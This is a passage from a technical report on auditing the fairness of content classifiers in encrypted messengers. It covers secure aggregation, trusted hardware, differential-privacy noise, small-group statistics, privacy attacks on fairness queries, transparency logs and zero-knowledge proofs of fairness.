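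The servers also wait for a minimum number of reports before they release a total. This minimum applies to the whole batch, so a batch of 10,000 reports could still include only one Maltese speaker. Geoghegan and colleagues illustrate the protocol with measurements such as people's heights and how long a task takes. No published work seems to use it to measure moderation or fairness.

#### WhatsApp's de-identified telemetry

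WhatsApp instead lets its server see individual records but not whose they are. As Meta (2021) explains, the app logs in and asks for a batch of anonymous tokens. For each token, the app chooses a random string and disguises it, and the server processes the disguised string with a secret key. Later, the app sends its usage data with a token over a connection that doesn't require a login, and other servers remove the IP address before the data reaches WhatsApp's server. That server can check that the token came from a genuine copy of WhatsApp but can't tell which user received it.

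Meta's system leaves each record readable, unlike secure aggregation, and a temporary pseudonym links records from the same phone until the app changes it. This lets Meta count the phones that had a crash without counting any of them twice. In an audit, however, the server would receive a readable record of each flag, linked to others from the same person. A rare language or an unusual pattern of flags could be enough to identify someone. Meta looks for data with a high risk of identification and stops collecting it.

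Another weakness of the tokens is that the server could identify who received one by using a different key for each user. The app can check for such keys, but when the security company Trail of Bits reviewed a different WhatsApp feature that uses the same credential system, it found that key changes could de-anonymise users (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). Meta (2022) also presents WhatsApp telemetry as a main use of the tokens. Meta introduced this telemetry to measure things like app versions, crashes and failed deliveries, and has published no fairness or moderation figures from it.

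#### Sealed hardware

Google runs analytics inside sealed hardware on its own servers. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the programs' source code and records each version in a public log, so outsiders can check which programs the phones have approved. The programs add noise before they release a total.

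Programs in the sealed hardware can read individual records, so they can do much more than add. In Google's Recorder app, a language model sorts transcripts by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). Only users who have agreed to help improve the app take part. The protection depends on the hardware, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of encrypted data or the time a program takes to run.

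A newer Google system combines sealed hardware with one-message encryption similar to *Willow*'s, so each phone's data would stay encrypted even if someone broke into the hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that Google is using the system with SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features such as protection from unwanted content. Developers want to measure the "true positive" rate of SafetyCore's classifiers across many phones and adjust the classifiers' thresholds.

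This is the closest published use to an audit of a content classifier on private messages. But Gascón and Raykova give no results, and they don't explain how a phone would check whether an alert was right. If they mean recall, phones would also need data on harmful content that the classifier missed. They ask whether a classifier might be less accurate in the lighting conditions of some regions, but report no plan to compare error rates between groups.

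### What a correct sum leaves open

Adding up the phones' tables securely does not fix missing or wrong labels in them. If nobody has judged a message, the phone can only count it as unlabelled, and if users in one group are too quick to call messages abusive, the total includes their mistakes.

Sealed hardware could provide a new source of labels. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a large language model inside it could rate the output of a smaller model on the phone. On a messenger, such a model could judge a random sample of messages, including unflagged ones, without anyone reading them. But the messages would have to leave the phone, which many defenders of E2EE would reject even if users agreed. The model's mistakes would also distort measured recall, just as human reviewers' mistakes do. If it misread the same dialect as the classifier did, it would confirm the classifier's wrong flags.

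Group membership is a similar problem. An app could ask users for their ethnicity and keep the answer on the phone, so no company would need a list like the one LinkedIn uses in its two-party method. People could still decline to answer, and the audit would need an extra row for them. If the flag rate were 1% for group A, 2% for group B and 3% for people who didn't answer, the auditor would know that the people in the extra row were flagged more often, but not which group they belonged to. The app could estimate ethnicity on the phone from a surname and address, but then the totals would have the same bias as any other proxy estimate.

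The facts an audit needs about a message may be on different phones. The sender's phone may store the sender's ethnicity, while the recipient is the one who can judge whether the message is abusive. Neither phone alone can count the message by both group and judgement, and adding up their separate tables doesn't help. If 2% of group B's messages get flagged and recipients call 1% of all messages abusive, those totals don't show how many of group B's flags were wrong. The sender's app could attach the group to the message, encrypted so that sealed hardware can read it but the recipient can't, and the recipient's app could pass it on with the judgement. An audit by language avoids the problem, because both phones can detect the language from the text.

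## How noise, rare content and small groups limit what can be detected

Secure aggregation can give an auditor exact totals, but differential privacy makes them inexact by adding noise. Whether the auditor can still detect an unfair classifier depends mostly on where the noise is added and how rare the counted event is. In the running example, the classifier wrongly flags 800 of group B's 196,000 harmless messages, about twice the rate for group A. This difference is easy to see under one kind of noise but undetectable under another.

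### The noise on 800 wrong flags

A way of publishing statistics is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. For counts, the usual method is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If one record can change the count by 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2 / ε. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, proves that this noise meets the definition by showing that moving the curve sideways by 1 changes its height at any point by at most a factor of e^ε.

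At an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. If the system adds this noise once, to the total, the published figure for group B will be between 796 and 804 about 98% of the time.

Local noise is much larger. Suppose 200,000 devices hold one message each, 800 of the messages were wrongly flagged, and each device reports whether its message was one of them. Under randomised response with an epsilon of 1, a device gives the true answer 73% of the time, so about 53,600 of the other 199,200 devices will also report a wrong flag. The auditor can subtract the number of false reports expected by chance, but the actual number varies. After rescaling, the estimate has a standard deviation of 429 and a 95% margin of error of 841, so the auditor can't tell 800 wrong flags from none.

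Comparing the groups is no easier. With a million devices in group A, the estimated false positive rates would be 0.20% ± 0.19 points for A and 0.41% ± 0.43 points for B. The auditor would need about 11 times as many devices in both groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If noise were instead added once to each total, the auditor could estimate the gap to within about 0.002 points.

Noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hides a single item, but most people send more than one message a month. To hide everything a person sent, the noise must scale with the most that one person could add to the total. The standard deviation rises to 28 for a maximum of 20 items and to 1,414 for a maximum of 1,000, which is well above the 800 wrong flags. Phones should therefore count flags separately from unflagged messages, since few people get more than a handful of flags.

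The phones also have to enforce the limit, which can bias the result. Suppose the classifier keeps misreading how ten people in group B write and wrongly flags each of them 30 times, while it wrongly flags 500 others once each. If phones report at most five flags per person, the total falls from 800 to 550, and all 250 missing errors come from the ten people the classifier treats worst.

### Privacy noise and sampling error

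Even an exact count of 800 is partly due to chance. With the same classifier and the same kind of users, another month might have produced 770 or 830. This sampling error has a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the count, here 28. An auditor needs to account for it when estimating how the classifier tends to behave, but not when reporting what happened in a single month.

This table compares the standard deviations for 200,000 messages, with one message per device and an epsilon of 1:

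| How common the event is | Expected count | Sampling error | Noise added once | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of messages | 100,000 | 224 | 1.4 | 429 |
| 0.4% of messages | 800 | 28 | 1.4 | 429 |
| One message in 100,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 429 |

Noise added once to the total count is smaller than the sampling error as long as the expected count is above two. Local noise, which is added to each user's report, is always larger than the sampling error, by a factor of about two for common events and 300 for the rarest.

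Noise added once matches the sampling error when the count is about 2c² / ε², where *c* is the number of items protected per person. That count is 800 with 20 items per person and an ε of 1, and 200 with one item per person and an ε of 0.1.

Watson makes the same comparison for rates. The noise in a group's rate is inversely proportional to the group's size, while the sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that size. The noise in the rate is therefore 100 times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000, and ten times as large relative to the sampling error.

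Chance and noise both make recall imprecise because there are so few labelled misses. In the secure-aggregation example, group B's recall depended on only four. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of 2, which puts recall between 73% and 89%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 widens the range to between 72% and 91%. Removing the noise would therefore help much less than getting more labels.

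Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2023), in *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest*, calculated how much protecting privacy hinders an audit that uses one fairness measure. They consider a social media platform that scores how relevant a job advert is to each user. The auditor recruits people whose group and qualifications it knows, and gives the platform a list of them and a trial advert. The platform counts how many people got each score, adds Laplace noise to the counts and returns them. The auditor then checks whether qualified people get each score equally often in every group, which is similar to checking for equal recall.

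To verify that no gap exceeds α, with a probability of error of at most δ, the auditor needs this many qualified people in each group:

- without privacy: (2 / α²) × ln(2 × groups × scores / δ)
- with privacy: (8 / α²) × ln(3 × groups × scores / δ)

With two groups, ten possible scores, a permitted gap of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the test needs about 1,340 people without privacy and 5,670 with it. Imana and colleagues prove that privacy multiplies the number of people needed by at most 6.34, and estimate that the factor is usually about four.

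Even a fourfold increase in the number of people is more than an epsilon of 1 requires. The factor of four arises because the proof reserves half of the permitted error for privacy noise, and halving the sampling error to fit the other half takes four times as many people. With 5,670 people, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.025 percentage points, compared with up to 0.66 for the sampling error. The extra people are needed only when epsilon is very small. At the lowest epsilon the theorem allows, which is 0.05 here (half the permitted gap), the two errors are almost equal.

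The result applies only to noise that a platform adds to totals, not to local noise. A permitted gap of 10 points is also of little use for rare content. To check for a gap of 0.2 points in a yes-or-no flag, the formula requires about 11 million people per group. This is far more than necessary, because the formula doesn't account for the fact that the rates of rare flags vary less.

### Randomising the group and the result together

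A device doesn't need to hide the language of a message if the audit publishes results by language anyway, but ethnicity is more sensitive. The classifier's performance for a user can also reveal their group, because if it makes many more mistakes for one group, a bad result suggests that the user belongs to it. In *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, Juarez and Korolova (2022) designed two local mechanisms that protect both the user's group and the classifier's performance for that user. They designed them for federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model without uploading their data.

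Each phone tests the model on its own data and puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. The first mechanism then takes three steps:

1. The phone randomises its group. With two groups and an epsilon of 1 for this step, it keeps the true one 73% of the time.
2. If the group changed, the phone replaces its result with 0, so that on average it adds nothing to the group it is pretending to belong to.
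3. The phone rounds the result at random to −1 or 1 in a way that keeps the average correct (0.4 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%), and then applies randomised response.

The server adds up the results for each reported group and rescales them using the group's true size, which it has to know. The second mechanism replaces the third step with adding Laplace noise to the result.

Juarez and Korolova calculated how large epsilon must be to keep the error in the measured gap below a given limit 99% of the time. These are their figures for the first mechanism with two groups of equal size:

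| Devices | Within 10 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | impossible | impossible |
| 1 million | 0.63 | impossible | impossible |
| 10 million | 0.23 | 1.86 | impossible |
| 100 million | 0.08 | 0.63 | impossible |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.86 |

Some entries are impossible at any epsilon because the random rounding leaves an error even without privacy noise.

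The real epsilons are higher than these, because one inequality in the proof points the wrong way. Suppose both randomisations use an epsilon of 1. A phone in the first group with a result of 1 reports exactly that with a probability of 53%. A phone in the second group reports the same thing with a probability of 13%. The ratio is almost 4, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1.38. *PCKV* (2019), which describes an earlier method of the same kind, has the correct formula:

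ε = max(ε₂, ε₁ + ln[2 / (1 + e^(−ε₂))])

Here ε₁ sets the privacy protection for the group and ε₂ sets it for the result. This formula changes the 1.86 in the table to 2.41 and the 0.63 to 0.90. The correction is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, so the number of devices needed is still the right order of magnitude.

The Laplace version has a more serious problem. Juarez and Korolova get their best results by giving phones that changed group a different amount of noise, but their proof only covers the case where all phones add the same amount. If the amounts differ, an extreme reported value is far more likely to have come from the noisier kind of phone, and no finite epsilon limits how much more likely.

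The first mechanism also fails for small groups. With a million phones, two groups and both randomisations set to 1, Juarez and Korolova's variance formula gives these errors for the smaller group's average:

| Group's share of phones | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 1.7 points |
| 1% | 15 points |
| 0.1% | 154 points |

A group with 1% of the phones has 10,000 members, of whom about 7,300 report their true group. About 266,000 of the other 990,000 phones also report that group by chance. Their results average zero, but the noise in them obscures the real members' results. Juarez and Korolova also found that the error grows rapidly for groups below 1%.

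They tested the mechanisms on a model that used sensor data to detect whether a person was lying down. They left out some of the data to make the task harder, which gave the model a false positive rate of 15% for men and 25% for women. They then used these results to simulate 10 million phones. With both randomisations set to 1, the first mechanism's average error was 0.08 percentage points. With both set to 0.1, it was 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect the ten-point gap between men and women but not the 0.2-point gap in the running example.

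Their gap is also a difference between per-phone averages, so a phone with five harmless messages counts as much as one with 5,000. It describes the typical user's experience rather than how the classifier treats the typical message, and an auditor of a messenger would have to decide whether that is the right measure.

### What exact figures give away

Publishing exact totals for large groups isn't a safe way to avoid the large errors that local noise causes. As the last section explained, subtracting one total from another can expose one person, even with a minimum group size of 100,000. If group B has 800 wrong flags with one account included and 797 without it, anyone who knows which account was removed learns that its owner is in group B and that the account had three wrong flags.

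Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) showed in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that publishing only the gap between groups doesn't prevent this either. In their setting, a company's model developers aren't allowed to see anyone's race, but a compliance team is. The developers send the team a model and get back a fairness measure, such as the difference between the two groups' approval rates.

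The developers can learn which group a person belongs to with a single query, by submitting a model that approves only that person. The gap will favour the person's group, and its size reveals the size of that group. A compliance team might reject such an odd model, but the developers can get the same information from two ordinary models that differ only in their decision about that person.

The provider of an encrypted messenger could do something similar if an outside body held the users' ethnicities. It could send one user a message containing a made-up word, then ship an update whose only change is to flag that word as well. If nothing else changed, the way the published gap moved would reveal the user's group. Rounding the gap would usually hide such a small change, but the provider could make the change larger by sending the user many such messages.

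The developers can work out everyone's group by solving a system of linear equations if they make as many suitable queries as there are people. They need fewer queries when one group is small. If that group has N₀ members out of n people, the number of queries needed grows only with N₀ × log(n / N₀), because the developers can search for the shortest list of members that fits the answers. Hamman and colleagues tried this on 100 people from an American income dataset, about 10% of them Black and the rest White. They recovered everyone's race using 40 nearly identical models, each about 86% accurate.

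Hamman and colleagues add noise to each answer. The usual amount depends on the worst possible dataset, in which one group has only two members and reassigning one of them could change its approval rate by half. In group B, reassigning one of 200,000 people changes the rate very little. But noise scaled to the actual group sizes could reveal something about them. They therefore use smooth sensitivity, which also takes similar datasets into account but gives them less weight the more they differ from the real one.

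The flag rates in the running example differ by 1 percentage point. With one message per person and one query at an epsilon of 1, the worst-case noise would have a scale of 50 points. Hamman and colleagues' formula reduces the scale to about 0.004 points. Their noise comes from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces extreme values, but it would stay within 0.05 points 95% of the time.

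The method is less convincing for small datasets. With 100 people, 40 queries and an epsilon of 10, Hamman and colleagues report an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.237 for worst-case noise. Those errors are hard to reconcile with their published formula, which, with ten people in the minority, gives noise with a typical size of about 9 on a measure that can't exceed 1.

An auditor who holds the underlying counts can more simply add noise to them and then calculate the gap. Changing one person's group takes 1 from one count and adds 1 to another, so the noise has to be twice as large as for adding or removing a record. The noise in group B's flag rate then has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 points. Further calculations on the noisy counts don't weaken the privacy protection.

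### Repeating the audit every month

Privacy losses add up. If two releases about the same people have epsilons of ε₁ and ε₂, together they have an epsilon of at most ε₁ + ε₂. An organisation's privacy budget is the total epsilon it allows. A monthly audit with an epsilon of 1 uses 12 of this budget in a year, and the limit on what can be revealed about a person rises from a factor of 2.7 for one release to about 160,000 for all twelve.

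To keep the yearly total epsilon at 1, the auditor can use a twelfth of it each month. If each person contributes one item a month, noise added once grows from 1.4 to 17, which is still less than the sampling error of 28. Local noise grows from 429 to about 5,400. It would be better to divide the users into 12 panels and query each panel in only one month, at an epsilon of 1. The monthly error, scaled up to the whole group, is then about 1,500. The auditor still needs a year of data to bring the error back down to 429 for a typical month, which has 800 wrong flags.

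Local noise has another weakness when a phone reports the same fact repeatedly. If the phone randomises its owner's ethnicity afresh each month and reports it correctly 73% of the time, the provider can take the more frequent of two possible answers after a year and be right more than nine times in ten. The phone can instead randomise once and send that same answer every month, but then the errors don't average out. Local noise also doesn't hide who sent each report. ICO's *Differential privacy*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, notes that it lets people deny what their record contains but doesn't stop others from linking the record to them.

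An auditor could promise to protect each message instead of each person. Each month could then have its own privacy budget, because a message sent in March isn't counted in April's total. But noise large enough to hide one message wouldn't hide a pattern across many messages, such as one person getting 40 flags every month.

### Small and intersecting groups

A classifier may treat young Turkish-speaking women worse than women, young people or Turkish speakers in general, which only an audit of that intersection would show. But ten languages, six ethnic categories, two sexes and five age bands make 600 groups. If the running example's 1.2 million messages were spread evenly among them, each group would have 2,000 messages and about five wrong flags.

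Because each message belongs to only one of these groups, the noise for each count is still 1.4 at an epsilon of 1. The sampling error is about 2.2, so most of the uncertainty would remain even without privacy protection. An auditor who tested all 600 groups at 95% confidence would also expect about 30 false alarms even if the classifier were fair.

The auditor also has to choose which tables to publish. Totals for women could be calculated by adding up the 300 groups of women in the full table, but the combined noise would have a standard deviation of 24. If the auditor instead published four separate tables, for language, ethnicity, sex and age, each would get a quarter of the budget, and the noise in each total would have a standard deviation of 5.7. This would measure the large groups more accurately, but no one could examine combinations of these traits.

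In a very detailed table, noise can hide the counts completely. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes a table with more than 50 variables, in which almost every record is unique and every cell contains zero or one. Noise large enough to protect anyone in that table would overwhelm the counts. Correcting impossible results can make the error worse. If a group has no wrong flags, its noisy count is negative half the time, and replacing negative counts with zero raises the average from 0 to 0.5. Across 600 such groups, this adds 300 wrong flags that never happened.

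*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how small a group can be before an audit stops being informative, even with exact data. If a system rejects 30% of all people, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to show a significant disadvantage. If it rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to show one, even if all of them are rejected. Smaller groups are in a "no-power" zone, where no result could be significant.

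For wrong flags, this limit mainly affects groups that the classifier favours. If the overall FPR is 0.236%, as in the running example, a group with no wrong flags must have about 1,560 harmless messages before an auditor can conclude that its rate is lower. To have a good chance of detecting a rate twice the overall one, the auditor needs about 5,000 harmless messages from the group. Noise added once at an epsilon of 1 barely changes that number, but with local noise the group needs about 1.3 million devices with one message each, even if its membership is public.

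Ferrara and colleagues use an ordinary significance test if at least 30 people fall into each combination of group and outcome. For smaller groups they use a Bayesian test, which starts from a prior assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. Their default prior treats every rate as equally likely, which is a poor choice for rare events. For a group with 100 harmless messages and no wrong flags, it would give an estimated FPR of about 1%, four times the overall rate. The auditor can use historical results as the prior instead, which seems necessary for rare content. The auditor would have to check that those results don't come only from larger groups, because the prior would then include the assumption that the classifier treats everyone alike.

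### Do minorities get the least reliable audits?

The people a fairness audit is meant to protect are often in small groups. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify systemic bias. An auditor could add less noise for these groups, but their members may need privacy protection most. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest groups were the most exposed to membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Hamman and colleagues' attack also needs fewer queries when the minority is small.

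The objection is strongest against local noise, which can hide a group of 10,000 people in an audit of a million. It is much weaker against noise added once. A group with 50 wrong flags has a sampling error of about 7, and noise of 1.4 adds almost nothing to that. If the auditor protects only a few items per person, giving up the group's privacy would hardly improve its audit.

The simplest way to get more data is to pool several months. A group with five wrong flags a month has about 60 in a year, and the sampling error falls from 45% of the count to 13%. An auditor who releases only the yearly total can also use the whole privacy budget on it. But a provider may change its classifier several times a year, so the total could combine results from a bad version and its replacement, and the bad version could go unnoticed for up to a year.

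Merging groups gives faster results but can hide a disparity. Suppose a small language has 5,000 harmless messages and an FPR of 0.8%, and the auditor merges it with a related language that has 95,000 and an FPR of 0.2%. The merged rate is 0.23%, about the same as everyone else's. Merging is safer when the auditor has reason to expect similar errors, for example because the classifier confuses the same words in both languages. Some fairness measures scale each gap by the group's size, which also makes a large disparity in a small group look minor.

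An auditor can also recruit more people from small groups. In Imana and colleagues' design, the auditor chooses the participants, so a group with 1% of the users can supply half of the sample. This works only if someone can identify the group's members and enough of them agree to take part. For a small language, testing the classifier on messages from volunteers may be better, since the auditor can collect several thousand harmless ones without using any of the live service's privacy budget.

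Where none of this is possible, the auditor should publish the range of rates that fit the data. If a group has 500 harmless messages and no wrong flags, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, about two and a half times the overall rate.

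## Checking that the published statistics are true

Error margins allow for chance and privacy noise, but not for dishonesty. A provider that publishes its own fairness figures has a reason to make them look good, and nobody outside can recount the messages. Readers therefore have to rely on several assumptions, and each has a partial remedy:

| Assumption | Remedy | Cost | What can still go wrong |
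|---|---|---|---|
| Phones report what they counted | Proofs that each report is well formed | A little computation and data per report | A well-formed report can be false |
| The auditor tested the classifier that phones run | Public commitments to each version | A public log and outsiders who watch it | The committed version may be unfair |
| The servers don't pool their numbers, and add them correctly | Separately run servers, or sealed hardware that attests to its program | A second operator, or trust in a chip maker | Secret collusion leaves no trace, and attackers have broken such hardware |
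| The provider doesn't hide bad results | Audits registered in advance | The provider can no longer choose dates, groups and measures afterwards | The registered measure may be a poor one |

### Well-formed reports can be false

The proofs in a system such as Prio stop a phone from reporting a negative number of flags or counting one message in two cells, but not from counting a message in the wrong cell or inventing a message.

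In the running example, group B has 800 wrong flags among 196,000 harmless messages. If someone set up fake phones that reported another 196,000 harmless, unflagged messages for group B, its false positive rate would fall from 0.408% to 0.204%, almost the same as group A's, and every fake report would pass the check. This would take only 196 fake phones if each could report up to 1,000 messages. With a limit of 20 it would take 9,800, so lowering the limit to reduce privacy noise also makes cheating harder.

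A security chip in the phone can make reports even harder to fake by signing a statement that each report comes from a real device and an unmodified app. This shuts out people whose phones lack such a chip. It also doesn't help if the provider, which writes the app, designs it to misreport. For example, the app could skip every second wrong flag in Turkish, and its reports would still be well formed and come from genuine phones.

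To catch this, outsiders have to read the app's code and check that phones run the program built from it. An auditor could also buy ordinary phones, send them messages with known labels and compare each phone's table, before the app disguises it, with the right answers. This tests the counting without using anyone's private messages, but it works only if the app can't recognise the auditor's phones.

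Users may have their own reasons to send false data. Scheffler and Mayer describe Pretzel, a spam filter for encrypted email, in which users can opt out by secretly performing the wrong calculation. This protects people who distrust the filter, but anyone auditing its results would unknowingly include their false data.

### One classifier for everyone

The provider can commit to a classifier by publishing a cryptographic hash of the model file. An auditor who later receives the file can check that its hash matches, and so can each phone. The provider doesn't have to publish the model itself, which matters when the people it is trying to stop would adapt to evade the classifier. Signal publishes most of its code but keeps its spam filter secret for this reason.

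A hash on a website isn't enough, because the provider could show one hash to auditors and another to some of its users. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023), in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, designed a defence for lists of known harmful files and links. It works as follows:

1. The provider hashes the whole list. It can include the app's program in the same hash.
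2. It adds this hash to a log that only ever grows. The log is a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one "root" hash is left. Changing any entry changes the root.
3. The provider signs the root, together with the time and the size of the log, and sends it to the phones with a short proof that the new entry is in the tree. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.
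4. Each phone checks the signature and the proof. It also compares the root with a public notice board, or looks for the signatures of outside witnesses who have checked that nobody rewrote the earlier entries.

If a provider gave one user a different list, that user's root would also have to be different, and comparing roots would expose it. This is meant to ensure that any two phones checking the same item in the same period get the same answer, wherever they are.

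Thomas and colleagues limit their design to exact copies of known material, and say that detecting new material requires further safeguards against false positives. But the same kind of log could hold a classifier's hash, since a classifier is also a file. The entry would have to include the threshold, because lowering it makes the same model flag more messages. If cheaper phones ran a smaller model, the log would list both versions, and the audit would need separate totals for each.

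### Servers that add honestly

With two servers, one honest operator is enough to keep the counts private, but both must be honest for the published total to be correct. In the earlier example with three phones, the servers' totals were 66 and 41, which gave the true sum of 7. If server 2 had published 38 instead of 41, the sum would have been 4. Server 2 could have done this without knowing the true count, and server 1 couldn't have noticed. A provider that ran one of the servers could subtract 400 from group B's wrong flags in the same way.

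The simplest remedy is for outside organisations to run both servers. Phones could also publish a commitment to each number they send, using a scheme that lets anyone combine the commitments into one for the total and check each server's sum against it. With 60 counts from each of a million phones and 32 bytes per commitment, the commitments would take up about 2 gigabytes per server each month.

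Neither remedy shows whether the operators are secretly pooling their numbers. Thomas and colleagues call the independence of servers an unproven assumption for encrypted services, since a government could order both operators to hand over their data. They also consider the security of sealed hardware unproven, because of the attacks on it. Their own design avoids both assumptions by never revealing to the provider whether anything matched, which also means it produces no totals to audit. An audit that publishes totals requires trust in someone, and it helps if the operators answer to different governments.

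With sealed hardware, the chip attests to which program adds up the numbers by signing the program's hash. This protects users only if their phones, or people they trust, can check that the hash belongs to a version that outsiders have inspected. Among the designs that Scheffler and Mayer reviewed, 82 required users to rely on something the server held or promised. About half of these mentioned a need for transparency, but only four included a concrete way to provide it. Attestation also can't show that the numbers going into the program are true.

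### Results that never appear

A provider that can choose which statistics to publish can understate a group's error rate without falsifying anything. Suppose a small group gets five wrong flags in an average month. In a year of monthly audits, there is about an 80% chance that at least one month has two or fewer. By publishing only that month, the provider could cut the group's apparent error rate by more than half.

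Registering the audit in advance stops the provider from dropping a measure that turns out badly. Before the month begins, the provider and the auditor publish the groups, the measures, the smallest acceptable sample, the classifier version and the date the results are due. If they put this plan in the public log, everyone can see when a result is missing. The provider also has to explain any audit that fails for technical reasons.

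The provider could still raise its threshold for the audit month and lower it afterwards, but the log of classifier versions would show both changes. The auditor could also register a whole year and choose the month at random once the year is over, if the servers have kept the totals.

Financial penalties can also discourage withholding. In a scheme by Kang and co-authors for certifying a model's accuracy, the provider and its client both pay a deposit before the client reveals the test data. If the provider then fails to prove the accuracy it promised, or refuses to try, it loses its deposit.

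### Proving fairness without showing the model

A provider may want to prove that its classifier is fair while keeping the model secret. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Blind Justice* and PrivFair also protect the model, but they need several parties to compute together, whereas the provider can produce a zero-knowledge proof on its own computer.

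The obvious method is to run the classifier on a test set and prove that each answer is correct for that model. This takes a lot of computation, and the result applies only to that test set. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRZK*, avoid both problems by leaving out the test items. Their proof uses the model's parameters, to which the provider has committed, and two summary figures for each input feature:

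- the difference between the two groups' averages
- the greatest distance between any person's value and the average of that person's group.

The result is an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average scores for any set of people who fit the summaries. The summaries could come from census tables, or a third party could calculate them from a private dataset and prove that it did so correctly, which took 13.6 seconds for a dataset of about 45,000 people.

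The calculation is easiest to follow for logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

limit = 0.25 × |sum of (weight × difference in averages)| + 0.5 × sum of (|weight| × greatest distance)

The 0.25 is there because raising the sum by 1 can't raise the score by more than 0.25. Suppose a classifier has two features, with weights of 4 and 2. The groups' averages differ by 0.05 and 0.10, and the greatest distances from average are 0.5 and 0.8. The part before the plus sign is 0.25 × (4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10), or 0.1. The rest is 0.5 × (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.8), or 1.8, which allows for everyone being as far from average as the most unusual person. The limit is therefore 1.9, which is useless as a guarantee because scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

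In a neural network, the system repeats a similar calculation for every layer, and the excess usually builds up. These are some of the results, for models that predict income, creditworthiness and reoffending:

| Model | Measured gap in positive predictions | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression, least fair version | 0.192 | 10.32 |
| Income, logistic regression, fairest version | 0.048 | 1.17 |
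| Income, neural network, middle version | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Income, neural network, fairest version | 0.007 | 54.79 |
| Credit, neural network, fairest version | 0.014 | 301.22 |
| Reoffending, neural network, least fair version | 0.249 | 172.99 |

All the limits are above 1, so none rules out even the largest possible gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the limit as a relative score for models with the same structure and summary data. Fairer models did get lower scores in those comparisons, but the size of the drop was a poor guide to how much fairer they were. Between the middle and fairest income networks, the measured gap fell by 93% and the limit by 4%. Across different tasks, even the order can be wrong, since the credit network has a higher limit than the reoffending network but a far smaller measured gap. Zhang and colleagues propose adjusting the score for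 a model's size, or publishing reference scores for each type of model.

The proofs are very fast. These times are for one processor core of a MacBook Air:

| Model | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (income) | 3 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 1.6 MB |
| Three-layer network (income) | 0.47 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 258 MB |
| Network with 25 million parameters | 51 seconds | 3 seconds | 648 MB |
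| Network with 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | 16 seconds | 1,175 MB |

OATH, an earlier system that proves a sample of individual answers, would take an estimated 115 days for a model with 42.5 million parameters. Proving the answers for a full test set would take about 17 years.

#### Why a proven limit isn't a measured disparity

Even a much tighter limit wouldn't show how a messenger treats its users. If the limit were 0.05, the true gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The limit would also apply only if the summaries described the messages people really send, which no census contains. Phones could securely compute the averages by addition, but not the greatest distance, because it is a maximum. The greatest distance also depends on a single unusual person, so it is hard to publish without compromising that person's privacy.

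The limit also applies to average scores, which Zhang and colleagues treat as equivalent to flag rates. The two can be very different. If every message from one group scored 0.69 and every message from another scored 0.71, the average scores would differ by only 0.02, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would flag every message from the second group and none from the first.

Finally, the limit covers all messages together and doesn't separate wrong flags from correct ones. Zhang and colleagues say their method can be extended to recall by using summaries of only the items that truly belong to the positive class. On a messenger, that would mean finding out which messages broke the rules, so the proof doesn't remove the need for labels.

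### Test data the provider hasn't seen

A proof based on test results can avoid the loose limits, but then the choice of test data matters. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found gaps between what cryptographic certification assumes and how audits work in practice. They propose a fixed order of events:

1. The provider commits to its finished model.
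2. The auditor draws a fresh random test set and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves, in zero knowledge, that the committed model passes on this test set.

The provider commits to a model before the test, so it can't adapt the model to the test. The auditor should not use a public benchmark or reuse a test set that the provider has largely seen. Once the model is in use, the provider attaches a proof to each decision showing that the certified model made it. If the classifier runs on phones, comparing the model file's hash with the certified one would take much less computation.

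Luck and colleagues also calculate how many test items an auditor needs. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and passes any model whose measured rate is at most t + δ, where δ is a safety margin. A model with a true rate of *t* or less should pass, and one with a true rate above t + 2δ should fail. With *n* test items, the chance of getting either decision wrong is at most:

2 × e^(−2nδ²)

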